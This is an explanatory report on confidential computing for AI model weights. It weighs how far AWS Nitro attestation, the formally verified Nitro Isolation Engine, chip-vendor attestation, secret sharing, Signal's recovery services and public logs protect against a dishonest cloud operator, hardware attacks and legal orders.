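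They disagree about what the product is for. An interposer is mostly irrelevant to a company that rents a protected virtual machine to keep out other tenants and remote intruders, but it is central if the company wants protection from the server's owner, who can open the case.

One clear advantage of operator signing after TEE.fail is that it ties a document to the operator. An Intel signature shows only that a report came from a genuine Intel chip, which anyone can buy and attack. The Ritual developer points out that Google publishes its firmware as a file, so someone could run the same file at home and get an Intel report that looks like one from Google's data center. Only AWS can sign a Nitro document, so unless an attacker has stolen a key, the document comes from a machine that AWS controls or from AWS itself. The developer doesn't regard Nitro as a TEE in the usual sense, because it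 lacks memory encryption of the Intel or AMD kind, but still calls it the cleanest of the three big clouds' models, because a relying party has only one document and one signature chain to check.

Responses to the attacks support the need for custody, meaning control over who can physically reach a machine. According to the post, every blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so, and none said that a valid attestation report would be enough by itself. For auditing AI systems, *Attestable Audit* (2026) likewise recommends that a neutral third party host the hardware. It describes large clouds as natural candidates because their data centers are hard for outsiders to enter.

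But a cloud operator can provide evidence of custody without signing the measurements. AMD's VLEK certificate already ties a report to a particular cloud company, while the Secure Processor takes the measurements and AMD certifies the key. An attacker with an AMD server at home can't produce a report under AWS's VLEK without obtaining that key. The attacks are therefore a good reason to require evidence of custody, but not to let the cloud operator vouch for everything else.

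The attacks reduce the advantage that Intel's and AMD's designs have over Nitro when AWS itself is the adversary, but by different amounts. A cloud company could buy one Intel server, extract its key in a laboratory, and then forge reports whenever it wanted. If the relying party didn't check which chip a report came from, this would be barely harder than signing a false Nitro document. Intel could revoke the key, but only if someone discovered the extraction.

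Based on the published results, if the chip is a current AMD one, the cloud would have to attack the server where the model actually runs. Staff would have to shut a server down to fit the interposer, steer the company's virtual machine to it, and change the hypervisor to help with the observation. AWS could do all this because it decides which server a virtual machine runs on. But the attack would involve several people and leave equipment behind, any of which could expose it. To produce a false Nitro document, AWS would need only a certificate and a signature. The chip-vendor design still makes a record harder to fake, provided that its measurements cover the software that matters, which on AWS they don't.

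### Legal orders

A government might gain access to an enclave through AWS without breaking any hardware. Eisoldt and colleagues cite the US CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can compel a provider to hand over data on its servers, even those abroad. Moving an enclave from Ohio to Frankfurt therefore doesn't by itself put it beyond the Act's reach.

The Ritual developer is more worried about secrecy. According to the developer's post, the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These demands for records can forbid the recipient to tell anyone about them. US law limits the letters to certain kinds of records, such as subscriber and billing details, so the post goes too far in suggesting that one would probably be enough to get everything from a cloud provider. Obtaining the contents of an enclave would require some other order. Other kinds of secret orders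 do exist, though, and an enclave's user could not detect one from an attestation document.

AWS says it has no mechanism for reading customers' memory, and it is less clear whether a court could make it build one. An order to write a new hypervisor or certify a false key is legally more contentious than an order to hand over data. A contract term that promises no operator access would probably not excuse AWS from a valid order.

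Splitting trust between a cloud and a chip vendor protects less against a government than against a dishonest company. AWS, Intel and AMD are all American, so the same government could approach both the cloud and the chip vendor. The post describes an explicitly speculative scenario in which an order makes a chip vendor disclose a processor's keys while the cloud supplies the encrypted traffic. AMD certainly holds the seed for the VLEK, at least.

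The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's firmware transparency before moving to Apple in 2025. She considers removing the host from the list of trusted parties a bad goal because no security layer is perfect. She thinks confidential computing should make forced disclosure too expensive to be practical, and that a provider wouldn't risk a whistleblower destroying its business. Her argument sensibly explains why a cloud provider wouldn't routinely spy on customers, but it is less reassuring to the owner of one extremely valuable file, who could lose everything in a single secret operation.

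### Choosing a host for valuable weights

An owner of model weights who distrusts the cloud operator should first decide whether the danger is an individual employee or the company. Nitro may be adequate against an employee, if the evidence for AWS's internal controls is sound. Against the company, a valid attestation document adds almost nothing, because it is AWS's own statement that the right program is running, and the owner already had AWS's word for how AWS behaves.

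Moving the key from KMS to a server outside AWS is still worthwhile, because AWS could no longer simply decrypt the data key. It would have to produce false evidence or read the enclave's memory. But the server can't detect false evidence, so the move makes theft more awkward without preventing it.

Switching to AWS's SEV-SNP instances doesn't solve the problem either, as long as AMD's report covers only the firmware. The owner would need a host where the chip vendor's measurement covers the kernel and the program that loads the weights, outsiders can rebuild everything the cloud supplies, and the relying party can put a nonce in the report. None of the five offerings Eisoldt and colleagues studied met all their requirements, so the owner should check a new service against these points before believing its description.

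Large models also need a GPU. Trask and colleagues ran a pilot of this approach with Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an NVIDIA H100 in Google's cloud. Outside evaluators tested the model with private prompts, and the design kept the weights from the evaluators and the prompts from Google. The pilot is useful evidence that a company will put valuable weights in such a system. But Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the pilot didn't test whether the weights would be safe from a hostile cloud operator. Only the evaluators had to protect their data from the operator, and their prompts were worth much less than a frontier model.

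The paper also says that a cloud provider who physically inspected the memory couldn't recover the data, which is too optimistic after TEE.fail. The owner of the weights should require evidence that the GPU and the processor belong to the same machine, because TEE.fail passed NVIDIA's check with a GPU from a different computer.

The host's incentives also matter. *Attestable Audit* recommends a host with no incentive to attack either side, which may rule out a cloud company that develops competing models. A host without AI products would have less use for the weights, though it might have weaker physical security than AWS.

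If the owner can't accept any of these risks, it has to keep the weights on machines it controls. In the opening case, the customer would then have to send its confidential records to the model company, and would need convincing evidence about what the model company's machines do with them.

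## Weighing the evidence that AWS cannot read customer memory

An attestation document is AWS's own statement, so a relying party that doubts AWS needs other evidence. Wilson lists four items in his 2026 slides: a paper on Nitro's security design, a term in AWS's contracts, a review by the security firm NCC Group, and a white paper on the Nitro Isolation Engine, the small component of the hypervisor that controls access to memory. He calls claims without assurance "veneer security". AWS wrote three of the items and commissioned the fourth. They can still be good evidence, but how good depends heavily on what someone examined in each case and what they took on trust.

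### The design paper and the service terms

The design paper dates from 2022, and AWS issued the current version in February 2024. Its central claim is that no mechanism lets any system or person log in to a Nitro server or read an instance's memory. According to AWS, staff who maintain a server can use only a limited set of administrative commands, all of which require authorization, are logged, and give no access to customer data.

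The paper acknowledges that this makes some faults harder to debug. When a subtle fault appears on a production server, AWS's engineers can't debug it there and have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate debugging hardware. This makes the claim somewhat more believable, because many engineers would know if it were false. But the debugging machines presumably let engineers see things that production servers hide, so a relying party would want to know that Amazon's attestation authority never certifies one, which the paper's account of operator access doesn't cover.

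No outsider can test the claim directly. AWS's terms for EC2 make customers waive any right to physically access its servers, and AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says only that AWS strictly controls entry to its data centers.

The service terms make the claim a contractual commitment. In the version of May 11, 2026, AWS states that "there are no technical means or APIs available to AWS personnel" for reading, copying or changing a customer's content on a Nitro instance. This commitment is slightly narrower than the claim in the design paper, which rules out access by any system as well as any person. AWS also promises in the terms not to use customers' content to compete with them, which partly addresses the concern about a host that develops its own AI models.

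A contract gives AWS a reason to keep its word, but a customer who suspected a breach would struggle to prove it. AWS holds the logs of its administrative commands, and the terms don't give customers a right to see them. Damages might also be small compared with the value of a frontier model. For beta services, the terms cap AWS's liability at 12 months of fees, and a similar cap on this commitment would make the contract a weak deterrent.

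In the opening case, the model company's weights run in its customer's AWS account. The commitment protects "Your Content", and AWS's terms assign its obligations account by account, so the customer could probably invoke the commitment for anything on its own instance. It is less clear that the model company could, so the company should have a lawyer settle this before relying on the commitment.

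The commitment also has exceptions. AWS's general customer agreement, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *AWS Customer Agreement*, lets AWS access content when necessary to provide its services or comply with a binding government order. Commitments that depend on AWS's physical security also don't apply on Outposts, which is AWS hardware installed in a customer's own building.

### NCC Group's review

AWS hired NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022, and the work continued into early 2023. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, describes it as an architecture review of the Nitro System's design, with a focus on specific claims that AWS had made about its administrative interfaces. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists seven claims about production servers:

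- AWS employees have no mechanism for logging in to the underlying server.
- No administrative command can access customer content on the server.
- Employees have no mechanism for accessing content on instance storage or encrypted network disks.
- Employees have no mechanism for accessing encrypted data that crosses the network.
- Administrative commands always require authentication and authorization.
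- AWS always logs access to these commands.
- Servers run only tested and signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can put code on a server directly.

NCC Group found "no gaps" that would compromise these claims "as a matter of design". Liguori, an AWS vice president, presents this as an affirmation of the claims, as do Wilson's slides, but that goes further than the finding. Reviewers who study a design can notice that it includes a command for copying memory, but they might miss a programming error that makes a harmless command return memory.

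Neither NCC Group's announcement nor Liguori's mentions inspecting source code or trying to break into a running server, so a relying party shouldn't assume that NCC Group did either. The report, by Redford and Kuan, includes a disclaimer that NCC Group's services don't guarantee a system's security.

The seven claims don't contain the word "memory". The claims about logins and administrative commands presumably cover it, since memory holds customer content, but they rule out only particular ways to access it. The seven claims also don't cover attestation, so all of them could still be true if the certificate authority signed a false leaf certificate.

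The last claim is the most relevant to a doctored hypervisor. If it holds, an engineer can't install one alone, because the deployment service accepts only signed software. AWS as a company controls both the signing and the deployment service, so the claim is little evidence of what the company could or couldn't do. Most of the claims are about what an "employee" can do, which fits this reading.

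NCC Group (2025) took a different approach to a rival product, Google's Confidential Space, mainly testing it in a production environment with some unreleased features turned on. The testers probed the exchange between protected virtual machines and the services that verify their evidence, one run by Google and one by Intel. This kind of test can find implementation errors, so it is a useful model for a second Nitro review, but it wouldn't show how the signing company guards its keys.

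The Nitro review also took place more than two years before AWS released instance attestation and more than three years before it released the isolation engine. AWS hired NCC Group again in 2025, but NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers AWS's managed Kubernetes service, which runs containers. Trail of Bits studied enclaves in 2024 but assumed that the hypervisor was honest and correct, so its study doesn't update the Nitro review either.

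### How the Nitro Isolation Engine works

The original Nitro Hypervisor enforced isolation between virtual machines and also contained device drivers, business logic and features specific to AWS. An error in any of that code could in principle have exposed a customer's memory. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that this complexity made it much harder to prove the hypervisor correct, and that the hypervisor had not been designed with such a proof in mind.

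AWS therefore moved the isolation logic into a separate engine. The design follows an idea that the computer scientist John Rushby named the separation kernel in 1981: a minimal program that keeps compartments isolated and leaves all other decisions to other software. The rest of the hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, where to put them and when to run them, but it can no longer access them directly. It must request any operation that touches a virtual machine's state from the engine, which checks each request before acting.

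The main hardware feature that the Nitro Isolation Engine controls is a set of tables for translating memory addresses. An address used by a program in a virtual machine is translated twice. The virtual machine's own operating system controls the first translation. The second, called stage two, determines which physical memory the virtual machine reaches. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, says that the engine controls the stage-two tables and separates virtual machines from the hypervisor and from one another.

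This improves protection against a rogue employee. Suppose an engineer slipped malicious code into the part of the hypervisor that schedules work. On an older server, that code might be able to read the model company's weights. On a server with the engine, it could only send requests to the engine, which should reject any request for the weights. To get them, the engineer would have to change the engine itself, which has much less code in which to hide a change.

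### What AWS proved

Formal verification proves a statement about all of a program's inputs, within a mathematical model of the program, whereas testing tries only some of them. AWS used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and about 330,000 by mid-2026. Amazon Science compares the scale with that of seL4, which first showed that such proofs were feasible for a realistic operating system.

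Part of the work shows that the code does what its specification requires. For each operation, AWS specified what must be true before and after it runs. The proof shows that if the first condition holds, the code finishes and the second condition holds. For example, a virtual processor might send the engine a request to turn that same processor on. A processor must already be on to send a request, so the specification requires the engine to return the error `AlreadyOn` and leave everything else unchanged. Proofs of this form also rule out crashes and common memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

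A program can match its specification and still leak secrets if the specification allows it, so AWS proved confidentiality separately. The property is called noninterference. Let s₁ and s₂ be two possible states of the server, and let ~ mean that an observer can't tell them apart. Every operation has to satisfy

```
if s₁ ~ s₂, then step(s₁) ~ step(s₂)
```

Amazon Science illustrates this with two simple machines, each with a public and a private register. Both public registers hold 0, but the private register holds 0 in one machine and 1 in the other, so an observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register is 1. The public registers now differ, so the observer has learned the secret, and the program violates the property.

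For example, s₁ could be a server with the model company's weights in a virtual machine's memory, and s₂ the same server with random numbers there instead. If noninterference holds, an observer outside that virtual machine can't tell s₁ from s₂ through the engine's operations. One consequence is that the engine always erases memory before giving it to another virtual machine.

AWS also proved integrity, meaning that operations on one virtual machine don't change another's private state. The confidentiality theorem, however, holds "up to permitted declassification flows", according to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who presented the work at a 2026 conference on theorem proving. The theorem permits these flows because some information has to leave a virtual machine, for instance when it makes a request. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on which flows are permitted, and if the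 list were too generous, the theorem would still be true but less useful.

### Operations and assumptions outside the proofs

Mulligan announced in December 2025 that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". Later descriptions are narrower. Chong and colleagues report covering the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility operations, and part of the handling of aborts, the exceptions raised when a memory access fails. They hadn't yet covered PCI device management or the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices to virtual machines.

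AWS has not verified the engine's operations for PCI devices, which is a significant omission. Network cards, storage controllers and GPUs usually connect to a server this way, and many can read and write memory without involving the main processor. A mistake that gave a device access to the wrong memory could expose a virtual machine even if the operations AWS has verified were perfect. There may be no such mistake, but AWS relies on ordinary testing and review for the operations that handle these devices.

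The operations listed also don't include measuring an enclave's image or signing its attestation document. An enclave is a virtual machine, so the isolation proofs should apply to one on a Graviton5 parent, but a relying party has no comparable proof that the register values are correct.

Every proof about software also rests on assumptions. Saidi names two, that the Rust compiler is correct and that the hardware is correct. AWS wrote the engine in a restricted subset of Rust that is easier to reason about, and the proofs apply to that source code. The processor runs the compiled version, so a compiler bug could introduce a flaw that the proofs don't rule out. Assuming correct hardware means assuming that Graviton5 has no design errors and, in practice, that nobody attaches equipment to the server.

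The model of the processor has to be accurate too. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* says the verification relies on a specification of the Graviton5 architecture, along with the Rust code and the security properties. If the real chip does something the specification leaves out, the theorem doesn't cover it. Timing is a common example, since code in one virtual machine can sometimes infer information about a neighboring one from how long its own memory accesses take. AWS's summaries of the results don't list protection against such timing leaks among the proved properties.

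Code that runs on several processor cores at once is also hard to verify. Mulligan says AWS used two more tools, Iris and Verus, to prove the correctness of the locks that keep cores from interfering with each other. Amazon Science has promised a later account of how the team reasons about concurrent code in general. Outsiders will need that account to judge how well the separate proofs fit together.

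### Access for outsiders, and GPU instances

When AWS launched the engine in June 2026, outsiders couldn't yet check the proofs. Saidi wrote that AWS planned to make the source code and proofs available to third parties for inspection. "Third parties" might mean the public or just a few reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

AWS has published AutoCorrode, the general library it built the proofs on, and a white paper on the proofs' scope and assumptions. In 2026, participants in a three-hour tutorial at PLDI, a programming languages conference, could work on examples from the project. These show that the method is real and that experts can learn it, but they aren't enough to confirm the final theorems about the engine.

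Full access would be very useful, because a reviewer wouldn't have to follow all 330,000 lines. Only a small part of Isabelle's own code can create theorems, so a reviewer could rerun the proofs and concentrate on what they assume and conclude. That would still be a big job, because specifications make up much of the text, and the reviewer would have to read the model of the processor, the definition of the observer and the list of permitted flows very carefully.

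The engine is always on for Graviton5 instances, but the M9g and M9gd families that introduced it have no GPU. In 2024, two years before the engine's release, AWSInsider reported AWS's promise that operators have no access to GPU instances. That promise is based on the older hypervisor design. Wilson's slides describe the engine's white paper as covering isolation "across all AWS workloads", and that wording could easily mislead the owner of a large model.

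AWS has not said, in anything about the launch, that the engine runs on a GPU instance. If AWS builds such an instance with Graviton5, the unproved code for PCI devices will probably matter most there, because the GPU will hold the model weights.

### From verified code to a running server

Even if the proofs are complete, a relying party wants to know whether they hold for one particular server. That depends on several assumptions, and each can fail separately.

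| Link | What could go wrong | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem to security goal | The theorem permits a leak that customers care about | Anyone with the proofs |
| Model to source code and chip | The model leaves out something that the real code or processor does | Anyone with the proofs, the source code and a Graviton5 machine, at least in part |
| Source code to binary | The compiler makes an error, or someone alters the build | Anyone who can repeat the build and compare it with AWS's binary |
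| Binary to server | The server runs a different version | AWS |
| Server to attestation document | The document comes from a machine without the engine, or from no server at all | AWS |

AWS's planned release would help with the first two links, and with the third if it included a reproducible build and the production binary's hash. Publishing more code can't help with the last two, because the server in question could still be running something other than the published engine.

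The attestation document doesn't close this gap, because no register covers the hypervisor. The document also doesn't state the server's processor type. A PCR0 value for an Arm image suggests that the enclave is on a Graviton machine, but older Graviton generations don't have the engine. A program in the enclave could read the processor's model number and include it in the user data, but a dishonest AWS could fake this too, because the software beneath a virtual machine can change the model number that the virtual machine sees.

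A relying party therefore learns from Amazon's signature and AWS's public statements that the verified engine is in use. AWS can also replace a running hypervisor, so a document describes, at best, a single moment. Saidi says that AWS will maintain the proofs as it adds features. A customer who relies on that must trust AWS not to install an update before the proofs cover it.

AWS could add the engine's hash to the attestation document. A relying party could then reject servers without the verified version, which would protect it from mistakes such as a server that had missed an update. A dishonest AWS could still sign a document with a false hash, but it would have to make a specific false statement that a whistleblower or a later investigation could expose.

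For now, the proofs are strong evidence that one carefully built component has few serious errors in the parts AWS has verified. They make accidental leaks and interference by a single employee less likely on Graviton5. They provide almost no evidence about what AWS would do under pressure, since it can write and sign a different engine.

### What an audit of the certificate authority would examine

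None of this evidence covers the authority that certifies the signing keys. There is a precedent for auditing such an authority, since browser makers require website certificate authorities to undergo regular outside audits under schemes such as WebTrust. An audit of the Nitro authority would have to go further, because only AWS knows which of its machines are genuine Nitro servers, whereas a website's owner can prove control of a domain name to anyone.

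An auditor would first need to establish what secret or hardware identity a machine presents to obtain a leaf certificate, who can enroll a new machine, and whether debugging hardware can qualify. The auditor should then try to break these rules, for example by having an AWS engineer with the highest permissions try, under supervision, to get a certificate for a key pair made on a laptop. The auditor would also have to examine how AWS approves and signs new hypervisors, since hypervisors take the measurements.

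The audit should cover a long period, such as a year, since a check on a single day shows only that the controls existed that day. Sampling certificates wouldn't be enough. If the authority issued a million leaf certificates in a year and one was false, an auditor who picked 1,000 at random would have a 0.1% chance of including the false one. A program would have to compare every certificate with AWS's records of servers and of the modules running on them. The auditor would also need some independent check on those records, such as visits to data centers to confirm that the listed servers exist.

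This comparison would catch only certificates that appear in the authority's own log, and someone with a second copy of the root key could issue certificates elsewhere without logging them. To rule that out, auditors usually watch the creation of a root key and confirm that it never leaves the hardware module except as an encrypted backup. AWS has been using the Nitro root for years, so a new auditor could only study the records of its creation and question the people who were there. If no outsider witnessed it, AWS would have to create a new root in front of auditors to provide the same assurance.

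## Reducing dependence on a single operator

A thorough audit of Amazon's certificate authority would need Amazon's cooperation. Relying parties can take other measures, most without AWS's help, so that no single company can deceive them without leaving a trace. They still have to trust somebody, and some of these measures protect a short key much better than a large model.

### Keeping the key with an outside verifier

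A customer who keeps the data key on a server outside AWS no longer has to trust KMS, but still has to trust Amazon's root certificate and everything AWS runs beneath the enclave.

Signal, the nonprofit behind the encrypted messaging app, has written a verifier that runs on each user's phone, even further from AWS. *Implement Nitro attestation* (moiseev-signal, 2023) added it to Signal's client library. The verifier takes an attestation document, the expected register values and the current time, and returns the enclave's public key if the checks pass. It trusts only the root certificate in advance, so it avoids the error in AWS's sample code. But Amazon controls that root, so AWS could still forge a document that every phone would accept.

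An outside server gives more protection if it limits and records releases of the key. For example, the company could require an employee to approve each planned start of the enclave, with each approval permitting one release. To steal the key with a forged document, AWS would have to use up an approval. If the real enclave accepts a TLS connection only to the company's server, it would then fail to get the key, and the company would see two requests for one start. AWS might explain the second request as a retry after a crash, but it would risk being caught. The record doesn't help if AWS waits until the real enclave has the key and then reads its memory.

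### Threshold secret sharing

An outside key server can also be hacked or misused. Threshold secret sharing divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them are enough to recover it, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it. The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, encodes the secret in a curve. For k = 2, the curve is a straight line, and the secret is its height at x = 0.

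Take the secret 12 and do all arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The owner picks a random slope, say 9, and computes a share for each of three holders:

```
f(x) = 12 + 9x  mod 17

f(1) = 21 mod 17 = 4
f(2) = 30 mod 17 = 13
f(3) = 39 mod 17 = 5
```

Any two holders can reconstruct the line and recover the secret. With the shares 4 and 13, they compute 2·4 − 13 = −5, which is 12 modulo 17. A holder with only the share 4 knows that the line passes through the point (1, 4), but learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one line through that point. Real systems replace 17 with a very large prime number.

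For k = 3, the owner uses a parabola, and all three holders have to take part. Two dishonest holders then can't recover the secret, but losing any one share makes it unrecoverable.

### Signal's account-recovery service

Signal users who lose their phones need a way to recover a secret key, and many people will remember only a short PIN. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang et al., 2024) describes Signal's design for this, Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3). It runs on Intel SGX enclaves in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP machines in Google's and Nitro enclaves in Amazon's, and recovery needs all three.

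The enclaves have to help check the PIN without learning it. Each cloud's cluster of enclaves creates its own random key for each user. When the user enters a PIN, the phone and cluster number i run a protocol that gives the phone

```
F(kᵢ, PIN)
```

where kᵢ is that cluster's key for the user and F is a function whose output looks random to anyone without kᵢ. The cluster learns neither the PIN nor the result. The phone needs the results from all three clusters to rebuild the secret. The clusters never communicate with one another, and they don't find out whether the PIN was right.

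A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, so each cluster deletes kᵢ after a fixed number of uses, u. Suppose u is 10. An attacker who controls two clusters can use them without limit, but needs the third for every guess and so gets ten guesses. Connell and colleagues give a general formula for a system of n clusters that tolerates t compromised ones:

```
guesses = n·u / (t + 1), rounded down
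```

With Signal's values, n = 3 and t = 2, the formula also gives ten guesses. It seems to give too low a number for other arrangements. If any two of the three clusters were enough, the formula would give 15, but an attacker who controlled one cluster could make ten guesses with each of the other two, for a total of 20.

Someone with physical access to a server might restore an old copy of its memory to reset the count of guesses. Signal therefore keeps the count on several servers in each cloud and modified the protocol they use to agree on it. An attacker has to roll back more than two servers in the same cluster at once to undo a guess.

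With SVR3, a false attestation document from AWS would expose at most one of the three values. Users still have to trust Signal's phone app. Signal also wrote the program that runs in all three clouds, so one programming error could affect all of them. Cost doesn't look like a serious obstacle. Connell and colleagues report a cost of $0.0025 per user per year and a recovery time of 365 milliseconds.

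Signal has nevertheless dropped SVR3. Version 0.49.0 of its client library supported production SVR3 enclaves, according to the release notes, and in July 2024 Connell and colleagues reported that an initial version of SVR3 had reached millions of users. On January 31, 2025, Signal removed a deprecated SVR3 field from its server code. By mid-March it had removed all SVR3 support from the client library, according to the notes for version 0.67.4, which don't include a reason.

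Signal returned to the earlier SVR2, which Connell and colleagues describe as running in a single trust domain, without the split across clouds. Early release notes describe the SVR2 client as an SGX client. In July 2025, Signal added another service to its library, SVR-B, which returns a token used in decrypting backups. Release notes from early 2026 list new production enclaves for both services.

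Signal also uses an unguessable secret for message backups. jimio (2025) explains in *Introducing Signal Secure Backups* that the user's device generates a 64-character recovery key and never shares it with Signal's servers. Even if the key contained only digits, it would have 10⁶⁴ possible values. However, a user who loses the key cannot recover the backup.

Funke and Gellert (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of End-to-End-Encrypted Key Retrieval in Backup Protocols*, favor this simpler approach. They find that systems based on user-chosen secrets can be much less resistant to large-scale attackers than recovery codes, and that added complexity often brings little extra security. Gupta, Kaptchuk and Miers (2026), in *Deploying decryption oracles for fun and non-profit*, object that some backup proposals depend on the certificate systems of enclave makers, where the theft of a few keys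 would be catastrophic. They propose replacing the backup servers regularly, with independent keys each time.

SVR3 is good evidence that a cross-cloud system can be built cheaply, but it has since been removed, so it is unclear whether such a system is worth maintaining. The model company's case is easier in one respect, because its data key is already random and needs no PIN or guess limit.

### Why model weights don't split as easily

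Signal's design combines the three results on the user's phone, which none of the clouds controls, but the key to a model has to be assembled on the machine that runs the model.

The model company could give shares of its data key to servers in three clouds, and each server could verify the enclave's attestation document before releasing its share. This would protect the key against one dishonest or hacked server. But all three servers would rely on the same Amazon signature, so AWS could deceive them all with false evidence and collect every share.

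The company could instead try splitting the weights between two operators. If one ran the first half of the model's layers and the other ran the rest, neither would have the whole model. But each would still have half the weights in readable form, and would see the data passing between the halves, which could help it train a replacement for the missing half.

Secret sharing hides more. For a layer with weights W and an internal state h, the company could choose a random matrix R, give R to one operator and give W − R to the other. With suitable modular arithmetic, each matrix looks random on its own, and

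```
W·h = R·h + (W − R)·h
```

so each operator can do part of the calculation. The problem is that both operators need h. If either also sees the combined results, it can collect pairs of h and W·h and solve for W. When h contains 4,096 numbers, 4,096 independent pairs are enough.

To prevent this, the operators would also have to keep h and the results in shares. Neither operator could then, on its own, multiply the shared weights by the shared state, so they would have to exchange messages for that step and for the non-linear steps between layers. This is secure multi-party computation, the same general technique the Fireblocks library uses.

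Running a large model with its weights split into shares among operators would be very slow. If a model has 80 layers, each layer needs ten exchanges between clouds, and each exchange takes two milliseconds, waiting for messages alone would add 1.6 seconds to each new word or part of a word. Each operator would also need to store a share at least as large as the original weights. For practical inference with a frontier model, the weights therefore have to be readable on some operator's machines, and the owner has to choose which operator.

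### Virtual machines that the chip vendor attests

With AMD's or Intel's protected virtual machines, the owner no longer relies on the host's signature, but still has to trust the chip vendor, the people with physical access to the server, and any software that the vendor's signature doesn't cover. On AWS, that software includes the operating system. Adding a NitroTPM document doesn't protect the owner against AWS, because AWS signs the document.

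Attestation on other clouds can have wider coverage. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) compares what AMD and Intel processors measure. AMD's report has one launch measurement, which covers the virtual firmware. Intel's TDX has a similar value and four more registers that software can extend after launch. Three of these registers cover the firmware's settings, the kernel and its start-up files, and the applications, respectively. Intel's signature covers them all.

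Another approach is to run a virtual TPM inside the protected virtual machine, where the host can't alter it. COCONUT-SVSM does this on AMD processors. AMD's attestation report could then cover the virtual TPM, which could measure the operating system. AWS customers probably can't do this as long as AWS doesn't let them supply their own firmware.

TDX measures more, but since TEE.fail a relying party that accepts Intel's signature also needs evidence of who has physical control of the machine.

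### Proof of Cloud

A company might claim to run its service in a well-guarded data center but run it in its own laboratory, where it can attach equipment to the memory. It could forward every request for evidence of location to a real cloud server. The Intel report and the location evidence would both be genuine but come from different machines.

Rezabek and colleagues, most of whom work at the blockchain company Flashbots, designed a protocol against this attack. It combines Intel's signature with one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. In the stricter of two versions, the company rents a whole physical server and installs its own hypervisor:

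1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor, the virtual TPM program and a small attestation agent. The physical TPM records these measurements in PCR17 and PCR18.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those two registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the matching public key.
3. The program in the protected virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key in its Intel-signed report.
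4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives the Intel report and a signed list of the virtual TPM's registers, both of which contain the nonce.
5. The verifier checks both certificate chains, the nonce and the key's hash, and confirms that the two sets of measurements agree.

If the company changes the hypervisor, PCR17 or PCR18 changes and the signing key stops working. If it substitutes evidence signed with another machine's key, the hash in the Intel report doesn't match.

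The agreement between the measurements does not identify a particular server because, as Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge, two servers with the same software produce the same values. The link to a particular server has to come from the restricted key, the provider's TPM certificate and the processor's own identifier.

The other version is for ordinary rented virtual machines, where the cloud provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. The program compares Intel's measurements with the virtual TPM's. However, nothing in hardware prevents the provider from misusing the virtual TPM, so the guarantee depends on the provider operating it honestly.

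Both versions assume that the cloud provider keeps intruders away from its servers, doesn't physically attack them itself, and certifies only genuine TPMs. Rezabek and colleagues justify this on economic grounds, arguing that the damage to the provider's reputation from an attack would outweigh any gain. Like Glaze's argument about whistleblowers, this argument is less reassuring for the weights of a frontier model. The protocol lets users stop trusting the company that runs the service, and the stricter version also protects them from a dishonest hypervisor, but neither version protects them from a cloud provider willing to physically attack its own servers.

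The researchers also formally prove that an attacker who controls the host's software can't fake the location. The proof assumes that the attacker can't forge hardware signatures, but TEE.fail made it possible to forge Intel's. An attacker with an extracted Intel key could probably rent a genuine cloud server, get real TPM evidence from it, and combine that evidence with a forged Intel report containing the attacker's own encryption key.

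A list of the processors in the provider's data centers should stop an attacker from using a key extracted from their own processor, because Intel's certificate for that key identifies the processor. Rezabek and colleagues discuss such lists, along with an Intel scheme in which a server's owner signs a statement that it owns a given processor. They expect it to be hard to persuade cloud providers to publish this information.

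Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype of the stricter version on Google Cloud and report that it adds little overhead to ordinary TDX attestation. They consider the TPM steps lightweight enough to repeat periodically, which is useful because each check describes only one moment. The protocol can't run on AWS's SEV-SNP instances without changes, because it needs registers for measurements taken after launch and AMD's design has none. Arm's design has suitable registers, but when the paper appeared, the researchers knew of no ordinary commercial hardware that included them.

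### Public logs of builds and certificates

A public log is a list whose operator can add entries but can't secretly remove them, provided that independent monitors compare their copies. A relying party can ask for proof that an entry is in the log. If the log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, the proof for a log of a million entries needs only about 20 hashes.

The model company could publicly log the PCR0 of every release. If customers accepted only logged values, the company would have to publish the hash of any special version that copies prompts before it could give that version to one of them. Someone would still have to rebuild each release from the public source code and look for logged hashes that don't match.

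If AWS logged every leaf certificate for Nitro, and relying parties rejected any that weren't in the log, AWS couldn't secretly issue a false certificate and later deny it. But outsiders would struggle to identify a false certificate because it would look like all the others, so the log would mainly help an investigator who also had AWS's internal records.

Rezabek and colleagues suggest a public register of TPM attestation keys. It would be more useful where outsiders know how many keys to expect. A server with a single protected virtual machine should have only one key, so a second would be a warning. A register could also reveal where customers run their systems, because the certificates often include the cloud region and zone. The paper suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a program prove that its certificate belongs to an approved provider without revealing which one.

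An operator can also ask another company to sign its keys. According to sysdesign-wiki's *How Meta Is Strengthening End-to-End Encrypted Backups* (2026), Cloudflare signs and logs every validation bundle for the hardware that protects Meta's backup keys. Meta also promises to publish evidence each time it deploys a new group of these devices, typically no more than once every few years. Amazon could do something similar for a new root certificate or hypervisor release, though it would be impractical for Nitro's three-hour leaf certificates.

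Logs can't detect a hypervisor that secretly reads memory, and they provide evidence of deception only after it has started. Such evidence may deter a company from spying on its users for years, but it can't undo the theft of model weights.

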